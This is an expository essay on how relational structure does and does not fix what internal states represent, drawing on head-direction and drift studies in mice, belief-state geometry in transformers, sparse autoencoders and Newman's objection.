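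Suppose a researcher recovers eight states arranged in a ring and wants to match them to eight compass directions. The first state could match any of the eight, and the rest could follow clockwise or anticlockwise. That gives 16 possible labellings that match neighbouring states to neighbouring directions. More recordings of the same kind will not reduce the number, because every labelling fits them equally well. Researchers therefore say that activity determines a ring only up to rotation and reflection. The line in the hippocampus had two possible labellings, and Rubin and colleagues used the mouse's position to choose between them.

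However, real neural structure may be less symmetrical than a perfect ring. Lässig (2026), in *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons*, used recordings from the visual cortex of a mouse watching films. Many neurons there respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. Lässig calculated how strongly the responses of each pair of neurons correlated. A decoder received only these correlations for 512 neurons, not the responses or the films, and had to predict each neuron's preferred angle.

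The decoder's average error was 25°, compared with 45° for an uninformed decoder and 41° for always giving the single best angle. It correctly judged whether a neuron's preferred angle was closer to horizontal or vertical 79% of the time, against 56% for always choosing the more common answer. It was near chance for oblique angles. Rotating or reflecting all its answers together reduced the average error by less than 0.1°, so it had recovered the orientation of the ring as well as the order of the angles around it.

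It could do so because the correlations were not quite symmetrical. If the correlation between two neurons depended only on the difference between their preferred angles, all the angles would be interchangeable. But in this mouse's primary visual cortex, neurons with the most common preferred angle also had the most similar responses to each other. When Lässig averaged the correlations into eight classes of angle and removed the asymmetry, matching to a reference labeled only 11% of the classes correctly, which is about chance, but still recovered their order perfectly. In simulations, adding this one asymmetry let the decoder recover the orientation of the ring in all 15 runs.

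This weakens but doesn't remove the limit on what relations can fix. The decoder had learned which angle went with which asymmetry from thousands of labelled neurons in the same mouse. A researcher with only the correlations could see that one group of neurons was unusually similar, but not which angle the group preferred. The outside information can come from other neurons, as long as someone has measured what those respond to. What the decoder learned also transferred poorly between animals. In tests on 33 other mice, populations drawn from one animal gave errors of about 43°, barely better than the best constant answer. Populations that mixed several animals reduced the error to 35–38°, but only when all the mice had seen the same set of striped patterns.

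### The same methods in artificial networks

In an earlier experiment, Lässig (2025, *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*) asked whether relations could reveal which digit each output neuron stood for in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Lässig measures ambiguity as H(I|R), the uncertainty about the interpretation I that remains once you know the representation R. It is about 3.3 bits if all ten digits are equally likely and zero if only one is possible.

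The method compares the incoming weights of every pair of output neurons, which gives a ten-by-ten table of similarities. It then tries all 3,628,800 orders of the neurons and chooses the one whose table best matches an average table from five networks with known labels. In networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the method matched every neuron to the correct digit. In networks trained without it, the method matched only 38% correctly, even though both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well. Good performance evidently doesn't guarantee that a network's internal relations are easy to interpret.

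Accuracy relative to chance also improved as Lässig added neurons. With just two, the method did no better than chance, because neuron A is exactly as similar to neuron B as B is to A. As in the mouse experiment, the labels came from elsewhere, here from the five reference networks.

The decoder that worked across mice has a counterpart for AI models. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) took separately trained vision and text models, which turn images and sentences into vectors. They looked for a rotation that would lay the cloud of image vectors over the cloud of text vectors, without knowing which caption described which image. They even split the data so that no image used for fitting had its caption among the texts.

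*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) first matched vision models to text models one pair at a time, and 68 of 105 attempts failed. It then combined all the vision models into one space and all the text models into another before matching, and no attempts failed. On average, the share of texts that ranked above an image's true caption fell from 14.6% to 1.0%, where chance is 50%. The paper gives a figure of 0.06% for CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. When the matched models were used to classify images into named categories, however, they were right only 19.6% of the time on average across ten datasets, up from 10.9%.

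The match is possible because photographs and descriptions of everyday scenes have similar structures, which are irregular enough that few other alignments fit as well. Both sets also came from one collection of captioned photographs, which must have helped. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) uses only the pairwise similarities within each space, much as Lässig did with digits, and finds non-trivial matches, though large problems of this kind remain difficult.

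Other studies look for shapes inside a single language model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) starts with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each internal state as a combination of a few features. It groups these features by how they tend to occur together, without specifying any concept. The groups included known manifolds for temperature and colour, as well as structures that nobody had described. This is probably the closest parallel to the discovery of trajectory phase, although the researchers chose their grouping method by testing it on concepts they already knew.

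The best-known ring in language models is the one for days of the week. Researchers usually construct it by averaging a model's states over prompts that mention each day, then fitting a smooth curve through the seven averages, so they choose the variable in advance. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the model's later processing uses the parts of the curve between the days. In Llama-3.1-8B, moving the state along the curve at an early layer changed the output little near each day and a lot between days, so the output changed in steps.

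Stating a clock time moved the state by at most 6.3° around the ring, compared with 44–60° between neighbouring days, so the gaps between days don't seem to encode time of day. Moving the state along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, whereas moving it in another direction shifted the prediction by one or two hours. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the states formed seven clusters and left the gaps empty. Like the four points on a circle, the seven days can form a ring with nothing on it between them.

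*Context Is King* (2026) uses persistent homology and other measures to check for rings in language models. Across eight models, those whose internal geometry better matched a ring described in the prompt were generally better at naming neighbouring items on it (rank correlation 0.83). This suggests the geometry is related to what the models can do, but the comparison includes only eight models and no intervention on the ring.

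### Newman's objection

How much can a researcher learn about what internal activity represents from its structure alone? The mathematician Max Newman raised a version of this problem in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the parts of the physical world we don't perceive, and Newman thought this theory could not support the knowledge Russell wanted from it.

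Shared structure is too easy to find. Any eight objects in a kitchen drawer can be matched to a ring of eight internal states. We only need a list of pairs that makes the spoon a "neighbour" of the whisk, the whisk a neighbour of the corkscrew, and so on back to the spoon, because in logic any list of pairs counts as a relation. If a ring of states represented whatever shared its structure, it would represent the contents of the drawer just as well as it represents directions. Bueno and Meier's *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection* makes the general point that any structure can be made to fit the world if the world contains enough objects. Finding the ring's structure in a set of objects therefore shows only that there are at least eight of them.

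Few people accept that conclusion. *Structural Representation Again* (2013) calls it incredible because it would reduce physics to counting, and infers that something must be wrong with the account of representation. The usual reply is to restrict which relations count. Russell himself proposed separating relevant structural similarities from accidental ones, as *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* recounts. The restriction matters because, as Lutz (2017) explains in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, a claim that some relations have a given structure is only a claim about how many objects there are, whereas knowing how the actual relations between them are structured is far from trivial. In the experiments with images and captions, for instance, the researchers had fixed the relation in advance as similarity between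 vectors, so they could not make any two sets match just by writing a list.

One way to choose the relevant relations is to count only causal ones. When a mouse turns its head by 45°, the activity moves part of the way round the ring. No similar causal relation connects the spoon to the whisk, so the drawer no longer qualifies. Some philosophers would instead keep every relation and specify which patterns are physically necessary. Yudell (2010) argues in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism* that this alternative effectively needs the same restriction.

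The causal reply handles the kitchen drawer case but only partly answers the question about north. If left turns move the activity anticlockwise, we can rule out the mirror-image mapping between the ring and directions. We still can't tell which point on the ring represents north, because a 45° turn moves the activity by the same amount wherever north is. That requires a link between a particular state and a particular direction, like the one blind mice had when smells on the floor determined their cells' preferred directions. Mice without sight or smell had lost this link, although they kept the relation between turning and movement round the ring, at least roughly.

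A similar limit applies to intermediate variables in a network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* suggests that an internal state can get its content from its causal role. In its example, a state represents that two facial expressions are the same because of how it depends on the inputs and affects the output. This account works only if the inputs and output already have content.

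*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) adds that the system must exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. Place cells may meet this condition. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and in several models of route planning, the brain uses the connections between these cells to find a short path to a goal before the animal moves.

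Language models also have many internal structures that correspond to the world. For example, their states for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, and Williams describes similar findings for places and dates. But a model trained only on text might have this arrangement because colour words occur in similar patterns in text, and it might use only those patterns. Williams takes seriously the possibility that such models represent the world as well as the text. To show that they do, researchers would need to find a task where the model's success depends on how well its internal structure matches the colours or places themselves, rather than how people write about them.

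## States defined by what they predict

Newman's objection shows that we can learn little about the world from structure until we decide which relations between states count. In computational mechanics, a theory of how processes store information about their past, only relations of prediction count. Two histories put a system in the same state if they lead to the same predictions about its future. The theory grew out of methods for identifying chaos in turbulent fluids, according to *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017).

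### Causal states

Suppose a device prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and keeps repeating this cycle. Its past output could be any of a huge number of sequences, because every third digit is random. But once you know where the device is in its cycle, the rest of its history won't help you predict what comes next. Long histories therefore fall into three groups: those that a 0 must follow, those that a 1 must follow, and those that a random digit follows.

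Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, call such groups causal states. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if

P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

for every possible future, however long. One way to find the causal states is to group histories by their predictions for the next symbol, then split any group whose members disagree about the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on. The word "causal" promises less than it seems to. It means only that one kind of event tends to follow another.

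Each causal state has a set of histories that lead to it, a probability distribution over futures, and an index, which Shalizi and Crutchfield call its "name". The index can be any label. We can therefore identify a causal state, and recognise it when it recurs, without saying what it stands for outside the sequence.

The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form the process's ε-machine. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that no other grouping of histories predicts better, that any grouping that predicts equally well needs at least as much memory, and that the best grouping is essentially unique. They measure memory as the entropy of the current state, which is about 1.58 bits for the device with three equally common states. The proofs assume that the statistics of the process stay the same over time.

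### Hidden states and beliefs

In a hidden Markov process, a hidden state changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current value, and emits visible symbols. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the symbols can work out how likely each hidden state is. This probability distribution is the observer's belief state.

Suppose the hidden state is either A or B. At each step it emits a 1 or a 0, and the probability of a 1 is 0.8 if the state is A and 0.3 if it is B. The state then switches with probability 0.1. Before seeing anything, the observer gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each.

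The first symbol is a 1. The chance of being in A and emitting a 1 was 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and for B it was 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The probability that the hidden state was A is therefore 0.40/0.55, or 0.73. The state may have switched afterwards, so the probability that it is A now is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or 0.68.

The second symbol is a 0, which A emits with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.7. The two products are now 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.14 and 0.32 × 0.7 = 0.22, so the probability of A falls to 0.38, then rises to 0.40 after the next transition. If the 0 had come first and the 1 second, the final probability would have been 0.51, because the latest symbol affects it more.

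For the general rule, let T(x) be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in hidden state i emits x and moves to hidden state j. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the belief after symbol x is

η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

In the example, ηT(1) is (0.375, 0.175) for the first symbol, and dividing by the sum, 0.55, gives (0.68, 0.32).

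With two hidden states, every belief is a point on a line between certainty of B and certainty of A. With three, it is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three certainties. These shapes are called simplexes, and the belief geometry is the arrangement of the beliefs an observer can reach within one. Two hidden states can generate the example's sequence, but the observer's belief can take infinitely many values.

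Swapping the names A and B changes the observer's successive probabilities for A from 0.50, 0.68 and 0.40 to 0.50, 0.32 and 0.60. This reflects the points about 0.50, but the distances between successive points are still 0.18 and 0.28. The predictions are also unchanged, because each state keeps its emission probabilities under its new name. The two ends of this line are easy to tell apart, unlike the points on a perfect ring, because a 1 has probability 0.8 at one end and 0.3 at the other. This difference doesn't establish what the hidden state is in the world.

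Two beliefs can also give the same forecast for the next digit but different forecasts for later ones. Suppose you start watching the device with the three-step cycle at an unknown point. If you see 0 and then 1, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the one after it must be 0. If you see 1 and then 0, the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 1 with probability 0.75. A predictor that kept only its forecast for the next digit couldn't tell these cases apart and would do worse one step later.

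### The first test in transformers

These examples suggest what a network trained to predict tokens should track. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Each state persists with probability 0.9. It emits its own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. The researchers trained a small transformer, with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, to predict the next token in sequences of up to ten tokens. The network received no information about the hidden states.

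Applying the update formula to every possible sequence gives a set of points in a triangle. For Mess3, these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Roughly speaking, each token shrinks the whole pattern towards one corner, and the next token shrinks the result again.

The researchers used linear regression to fit a map from the final residual stream to the three probabilities. They plotted its output and saw the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, which means the estimated probabilities were typically off by roughly 0.02.

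Several controls tested whether the map from 64 dimensions to two could have produced the fractal by accident. A map fitted on 20% of the data had a similar error on the other 80%. A map fitted after shuffling which sequence went with which point of the fractal sent everything to the middle of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually over training, and the map's error fell as the network's predictions improved.

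Since beliefs in Mess3 correspond closely to next-token predictions, the researchers also used a process that repeats two random bits followed by their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the network's states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the true beliefs, but only 31% of the variation in distances between next-token predictions. The researchers could read the beliefs only from all the layers together. This makes sense because the final layer only has to encode the next-token prediction, so it can lose distinctions between beliefs that give the same prediction.

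The experiment did not test whether the network used these beliefs. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the XOR task but whose belief geometry is not linear. Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a linear representation, even if training tends to produce one.

### How attention approximates the update

The update formula processes a sequence one token at a time, but attention processes all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 handle this difference. The attention head performs a simpler calculation, starting with the belief an observer would have before seeing any tokens and adding a separate correction for each token as if the others weren't there. Older tokens get smaller corrections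 because the hidden state has had more chances to change.

In the example with A and B, each transition multiplies a correction by 0.8. A single 1 raises the probability of A by 0.18 after one transition and by 0.15 after two. For two 1s in a row, the simpler calculation gives 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.18 = 0.83, while the exact answer is 0.78. The sum is too high because the first 1 made a second 1 more likely, so the second should have raised the probability of A by less.

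In Mess3, the factor is 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of switching to each of the other two hidden states. When x was 0.15, each step back multiplied the attention weight by about 0.55, as predicted. The points after attention formed a fractal that differed from the belief geometry, and the feed-forward network then transformed it into that geometry.

The theory also predicted that transformers with a single head would fail when x is above one third. The factor is then negative, so a token's correction should change sign with every step, but attention weights cannot be negative. As predicted, single-head transformers represented the beliefs incompletely and made worse predictions, and adding a second head fixed the problem. This is stronger evidence than the fractal alone, because the theory predicted how the network would calculate its beliefs as well as what they would look like. The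 match was closest when the hidden states were only moderately informative about the tokens. The theory does not yet describe the feed-forward step in detail.

### Processes with several parts

The number of dimensions needed to track a joint belief grows quickly with the number of parts it covers. For five independent parts, each with a belief that has three entries, the joint belief has 3⁵ = 243 entries. It needs 242 dimensions, one fewer because the entries must sum to 1. Five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, and they lose no information if the parts stay independent once the tokens are known.

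In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on such a process. Each combination of outputs from the five parts had its own token, one of 432, so the parts could not be identified from the vocabulary alone. At the end of training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream. The theory predicts 10 for separate beliefs and 135 for a joint one. The parts also occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. Larger networks with plenty of room for the joint belief gave similar results.

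The researchers then replaced a share of the tokens with random ones. For an observer who doesn't know which tokens are genuine, the best predictions require tracking correlations between the parts, not just a separate belief about each. The networks still compressed their activity to about ten dimensions early in training. When there was a lot of noise, they gradually expanded it again to predict better. Separate variables in a network could therefore reflect a bias in how networks learn rather than how the world divides up.

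### Larger language models

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* that pretrained language models can predict hidden Markov processes first presented in a prompt, with accuracy close to the theoretical best. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the beliefs themselves in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 processes and fitted linear maps from activity to beliefs over the last 5,000 positions, where the models' predictions had stopped improving. The best layer gave an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process, while shuffled or random beliefs gave very low scores.

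They also edited the residual stream at the last ten positions to match a different belief. Edits in the later layers moved the model's prediction close to the one the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not produce the target prediction.

These results warrant caution. Beliefs were often surprisingly easy to decode even when the letters came from a simplified process with no long-range structure. The models also predicted less well than the R² values suggest. Qwen3.5-9B typically did about as well as a rule that used only the last three to five letters. And because a belief determines the next-token probabilities, editing the belief usually changes those too. However, for two of the four families of processes, the models' activity carried more information about beliefs than next-token probabilities could supply. Balcells and colleagues could change this extra information without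 changing the next prediction, but they don't know whether it affects later ones.

Knowing that the models represent beliefs doesn't tell us how they compute them. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared language models with several candidate algorithms and found that no single class of algorithm explained the models' predictions for every process and sequence length.

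Letters from an artificial process also differ greatly from ordinary text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) steered a language model along one of eight unrelated directions while it wrote. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next and occasionally moved to a neighbouring direction on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text, and a linear map recovered the ideal observer's beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. For a second network, trained on text that jumped between the directions in no particular order, the R² was 0.41. Most of the first network's score therefore came from recognising the directions, and only the remaining 0.08 could reflect knowledge of how they followed one another.

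The ring had a clearer effect on how the first network arranged the eight states. Jerpelea averaged the network's activity for each state, using only tokens from before the first switch so that traces of a neighbouring state couldn't create a ring. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one fitted these averages best. This arrangement shows which states the network treats as similar. It differs from the belief geometry, where a belief is a point that moves as evidence arrives. A ring of weekdays in a language model also shows similarity, so finding one doesn't show that the model holds probabilities over the days.

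### What the method needs in advance

All these experiments began with a process that the researchers had designed. They needed its probabilities to calculate the beliefs, and nobody has a comparable set of probabilities for English. Shai and colleagues point out that even a realistic board game would have more belief dimensions than the residual stream, so a network would have to compress them in some unknown way. Researchers can estimate causal states from observations alone, for instance with the methods in *Inferring Kernel ε-Machines* (2024), but doing so for a language would be a much larger task.

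Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for simplexes in Gemma-2-9B without specifying a process. Levinson grouped features from a sparse autoencoder, tested which groups' activity fitted a simplex, and chose 13 for closer study. A group can fit a simplex without representing a belief if each feature simply covers a different kind of context. Levinson therefore checked whether position in the simplex predicted the model's output better than the best single feature did. Five groups passed this test, and none of three random groups did.

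Only one of the five also responded well to steering. Its corners seemed to correspond to first-, second- and third-person text, but an evaluator could hardly recognise the second-person corner. That group's steering score was 0.42, not far above the 0.36 that one of the random groups reached. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

The linear maps have the same weakness as other probes, since researchers fit them to an answer they already have. This matters less for the small networks, because Piotrowski and colleagues recovered the fractals mainly with PCA, which does not use the true beliefs, and the count of 11 dimensions for the five-part process did not depend on a fitted map either. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that their results for large models still lack this kind of support.

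Researchers also have to choose what the beliefs are about. Infinitely many hidden Markov processes can generate the same sequences, and a belief over the hidden states of one is not a belief over those of another. These processes all give the same predictions. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) gives an extreme example. Some sequences would require infinitely many hidden states, but can be predicted from a short list of numbers using mathematics borrowed from quantum systems. Transformers and recurrent networks trained on these sequences, running on ordinary hardware, represented the list almost perfectly. The numbers need not be probabilities of anything hidden, so "belief" here can only mean a set of expectations about future tokens.

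### Prediction and reference

Suppose A is rainy weather, B is dry weather, and a 1 means a colleague has brought an umbrella. Or suppose A is a worn machine, B is a sound one, and a 1 means an item has failed inspection. If the probabilities are the same in both cases, the sequences, causal states and belief geometry are the same too. A network trained only on the digits could not distinguish umbrellas from faulty parts, and neither could a researcher who had only the network. Natural language is far less symmetrical, which must rule out many alternative interpretations. But someone still has to link the words to actual rain, just as the head-direction ring needed a link to north.

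Predictive states also don't correspond one-to-one with ordinary referents. A belief that it is raining with probability 0.68 and a belief that it is raining with probability 0.78 are different states about the same thing. A perfect predictor could also treat drizzle and heavy rain as one state if they had exactly the same effect on all future digits. An account of reference would need to explain why the two beliefs are about the same thing and why drizzle and heavy rain are different things.

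### When a physical system has beliefs

These experiments compared networks with an observer whose beliefs the researchers had calculated. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) instead ask when it is consistent to describe a physical system as holding beliefs at all, given only how its internal state changes in response to inputs.

Their interpretation of a system has two parts. A map ψ assigns each internal state y a probability distribution over some hidden variable H. A model κ gives the probability of each next hidden value and input, given the current hidden value. Together, ψ and κ determine what the system in state y should expect. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever input s can take the system from y to y′,

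P(h′, s | y) = P(s | y) × ψ(h′ | y′)

for every hidden value h′. The left side and P(s | y) come from the expectations in state y. The equation therefore requires the belief assigned to the new state to be the one that Bayes' rule gives after input s.

One of their examples is a counter that stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. We can interpret its reading as a belief about which of two biased coins is producing the results. Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4, and the counter starts at zero with both equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first coin by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. A reading of 2 therefore means odds of 9 to 1, or a belief of 0.9 that the first coin is producing the results.

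But coins that land heads with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 work just as well. Each head then doubles the odds, and a reading of 2 means odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. Both interpretations satisfy the equation for every input, so no measurement of the counter's internal dynamics could favour one of them.

The equation doesn't include the real environment either, so a consistent belief can be wrong. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the counter moves back and forth between two readings. Under either interpretation, those readings represent beliefs about independent tosses, so they never capture the alternation. A system could therefore misrepresent its surroundings in a clear sense, but only after someone has chosen the interpretation.

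Consistency is still restrictive. Every system has a trivial interpretation, in which the hidden variable never varies, and many systems have no other. A system with finitely many states can have a non-trivial interpretation only if some transitions are impossible. If noise can take it from any state to any other whatever the input, it has only the trivial one. Real neurons are noisy and transformers only approximate the Bayesian update, so the exact equation is probably too strict for both. Virgo and colleagues expect similar equations to exist for approximate reasoning but do not provide one.

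They also leave open the possibility that something beyond the internal dynamics, such as a designer's intent or what evolution selected for, could decide between consistent interpretations. If someone built the counter to detect coins with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, that would be a reason to read 2 as a belief of 0.9, even though 2 would mean something else in an identical counter built for a different pair of coins.

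## When an internal pattern changes what it stands for

The coin counter's readings could change meaning while the counter stayed the same. In brains, the patterns themselves also change. An animal can keep recognising an odour for weeks while the activity the odour produces in part of its brain changes almost completely.

### Sawdust before and after banana

*How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world* (Skarda and Freeman, 1987) describes recordings from thirsty rabbits that learned to tell two odours apart. The rabbits learned to lick in response to one odour, which was followed by water after two seconds, and only sniffed at the other, which was followed by nothing. Each rabbit had a grid of 64 electrodes on its olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to receive signals from the nose. Each electrode recorded the combined activity of thousands of cells.

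When a rabbit inhaled, all the electrodes recorded nearly the same wave. The wave's shape differed from sniff to sniff, but its height varied across the grid in a pattern that identified the odour. In four of the five rabbits, this pattern distinguished the odours far better than chance. The fifth rabbit failed to tell the odours apart, and its recordings didn't distinguish them either.

The patterns were stable from session to session as long as the training stayed the same. But when the researchers introduced a new rewarded odour, or stopped rewarding an old one, the whole set of patterns appeared to change. Freeman (1991), in *The Physiology of Perception*, describes a rabbit that learned to respond to sawdust and then learned to recognise banana. When it smelled sawdust again, the pattern was different. Freeman took this to mean that experience influences activity in the olfactory bulb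 more than the stimulus does.

That conclusion is too strong for the measurements. The change after new training was only 7% as large as the ordinary variation between sessions with the same training, so a single pair of maps could easily exaggerate it. Later work supports the basic finding. According to *Computation in the olfactory system* (2005), the responses of the bulb's output cells depend substantially on what an odour signals to the animal. But *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that these cells' responses stay relatively stable over months. Both results could be right if new training alters the patterns but time alone mostly doesn't.

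Skarda and Freeman used the recordings to argue against the classical picture of thought. In the version they criticised, a symbol must be independent of context, with a distinct physical property for each distinct meaning. A sawdust pattern that depends on whether the rabbit has learned the smell of bananas doesn't fit this description, and they concluded that a theory of odour recognition could do without symbols. In *Chaos, symbols, and connectionism*, a reply published alongside, Barnden (1987) was not convinced that the findings seriously threatened the comparison with digital computers.

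A computer can move a file to another part of its memory and still find it if it updates its record of where the file is. The rabbits' changing patterns therefore count against a symbol with one permanent physical form, but not against one whose form changes while the rest of the brain adjusts.

### How fast neural codes drift

Representational drift is a gradual change in how neurons respond to the same stimulus or situation, without any obvious new learning. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) measured it one stage beyond the olfactory bulb, in an area that many researchers thought determined an odour's identity. They cemented fine probes to the skulls of six mice, followed 379 neurons for 32 days, and presented the same four or eight odours every eight days.

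Within a single day, the neurons' responses were very consistent (R² = 0.94). Between days, R² fell from 0.52 after 8 days to 0.31 after 16 and 0.08 after 32. Only 2.8% of the neurons kept stable responses throughout, and a linear classifier trained on the first day was close to chance by the last. The share of neurons responding to an odour hardly changed, so the area hadn't stopped responding. The changes accumulated over time. If each day's activity had varied around a fixed pattern, days far apart would have been as similar as days close together.

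Schoonover and colleagues also measured the drift as the angle between the population's responses on different days, where 0° means identical patterns and 90° means uncorrelated ones. After subtracting the variation within a day, they found an average drift of 1.3° per day. When mice smelled an odour every day, the response to it drifted by only 0.4° per day, compared with 0.9° for unfamiliar odours. Once the daily exposure stopped, responses to familiar and unfamiliar odours drifted equally fast.

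In another test, one odour came with an electric shock. The mice kept trying to escape that odour for the rest of the experiment, although its pattern drifted about as fast as those of the other odours. Either the areas that control escape adjusted to the changing pattern, or they relied on input from elsewhere, such as the more stable olfactory bulb.

Drift is faster for some stimuli and neurons than for others. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) cites a study of mouse visual cortex in which responses to moving stripes were stable for weeks, while responses to natural films changed considerably. *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift* notes that even within one brain area, some neurons keep the same tuning for days and others don't.

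### What survives the drift

Suppose one neuron fires at the left end of a maze and another at the right end, and a month later they have swapped roles. A decoder that used the old labels would mistake each end for the other. But the two ends still produce different patterns, separated by the same distance as before.

Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, found something similar on a much larger scale. They recorded over 110,000 neurons in six mice that walked around a figure-of-eight maze in up to 14 sessions over 47 days. Activity at the same places had an average correlation of 0.47 between neighbouring sessions and 0.12 between the sessions furthest apart.

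The relations between places changed far less. Peters and colleagues divided the maze into 36 segments and, for each session, calculated how similar the population's activity was in every pair of segments. The resulting 36-by-36 tables had an average correlation of 0.96 between sessions. Rotating the state space, with a reflection where needed, could therefore align the activity from two sessions, and it raised their average correlation from 0.33 to 0.98.

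Some of this stability is unsurprising, because any code that changes smoothly along a track will make neighbouring places look alike. The researchers' main comparison does not control for this similarity, since shuffling the places removes it. They also needed to know where the mouse was in both sessions to find the rotation. Still, the result shows that a population can keep its geometry while its individual cells change their tuning. The geometry did not last in the earlier odour experiment, where Schoonover and colleagues found that the similarities between odours also changed over the 32 days, until they were nearly as different as if the odours had been shuffled. They had chosen the odours to be very dissimilar, so there may have been little structure to preserve.

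Part of the measured drift may come from the animals' behaviour. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* argues that animals can change how they take in an unchanging stimulus. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* found similar drift in areas that did not respond reliably to the images shown, which suggests a general influence such as arousal or running. Peters and colleagues removed the effects of position, speed, acceleration and the force the mice exerted, and most of the drift remained. The amount of drift also rose and fell together in all four brain regions they compared. That could reflect a process shared across the cortex, unmeasured behaviour such as eye movements, or errors in matching cells between sessions.

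When neurons' tuning drifts, the rest of the brain might use correlations between the neurons to keep interpreting their activity. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, simulated a decoder that was given the neurons' tuning on the first day and only their activity afterwards. Each day, it used the correlations to update its estimates of their tuning. The neurons were tuned to directions, and correlations alone couldn't determine which direction was north, so the decoder inferred that from the previous day's estimates.

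The method worked better when a few neurons changed a lot than when all of them changed a little, because small changes are easy to mistake for noise. Micou and O'Leary found such sudden jumps in recordings from two areas of the mouse cortex. This makes their proposal more plausible, but nobody has yet shown that the brain uses a decoder of this kind.

### Dictionaries of directions

Researchers often give each direction in a trained language model's activity a permanent label, using a sparse autoencoder's list of features as a dictionary of directions. This might seem safe because the model's weights don't change from day to day.

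Suppose the state is (3, 4), and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the state from 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, a total of 7. It could also use 5 units of the third direction alone. Training favours the second solution, because it minimises

Σₜ ( |xₜ − Dzₜ|² + λR(zₜ) )

where xₜ is the model's state at token t, D is the dictionary and zₜ lists the amount of each direction. The first term is the error in rebuilding the state. R is a penalty, usually the total of the amounts, and λ sets its importance. To label a direction, or feature, researchers look at the passages where it is most active. If these are all about universities, they call it a university feature and expect that meaning to hold wherever it appears.

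In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that this method treats tokens as independent. The formula adds up a separate penalty for every token. A sum of penalties corresponds to a product of probabilities, and probabilities multiply this way when events are independent, like rolls of a die. A "Harry Potter" feature that stays active for ten tokens in a row therefore receives the same penalty as one that is active at ten scattered tokens. The method also assumes that about the same number of features are active at every position.

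Lubana and colleagues compared these assumptions with the activity of two language models on ordinary text. The number of dimensions needed to describe the states rose steadily with position in the text, and the correlation between states a given distance apart also depended on position. Combining the states at the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a state, so the tokens are clearly not independent. However, the penalty expresses only an initial expectation, and an autoencoder can still learn a feature that stays active for a whole paragraph if the data strongly favour it.

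Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each state into two parts:

xₜ = pₜ + nₜ

An attention mechanism builds the predictable part, p, from the states at earlier tokens. The new part, n, is the remainder, and only n has to be sparse. The mechanism also uses the current state to choose which earlier states to draw on, so p is not strictly predictable from the earlier states alone.

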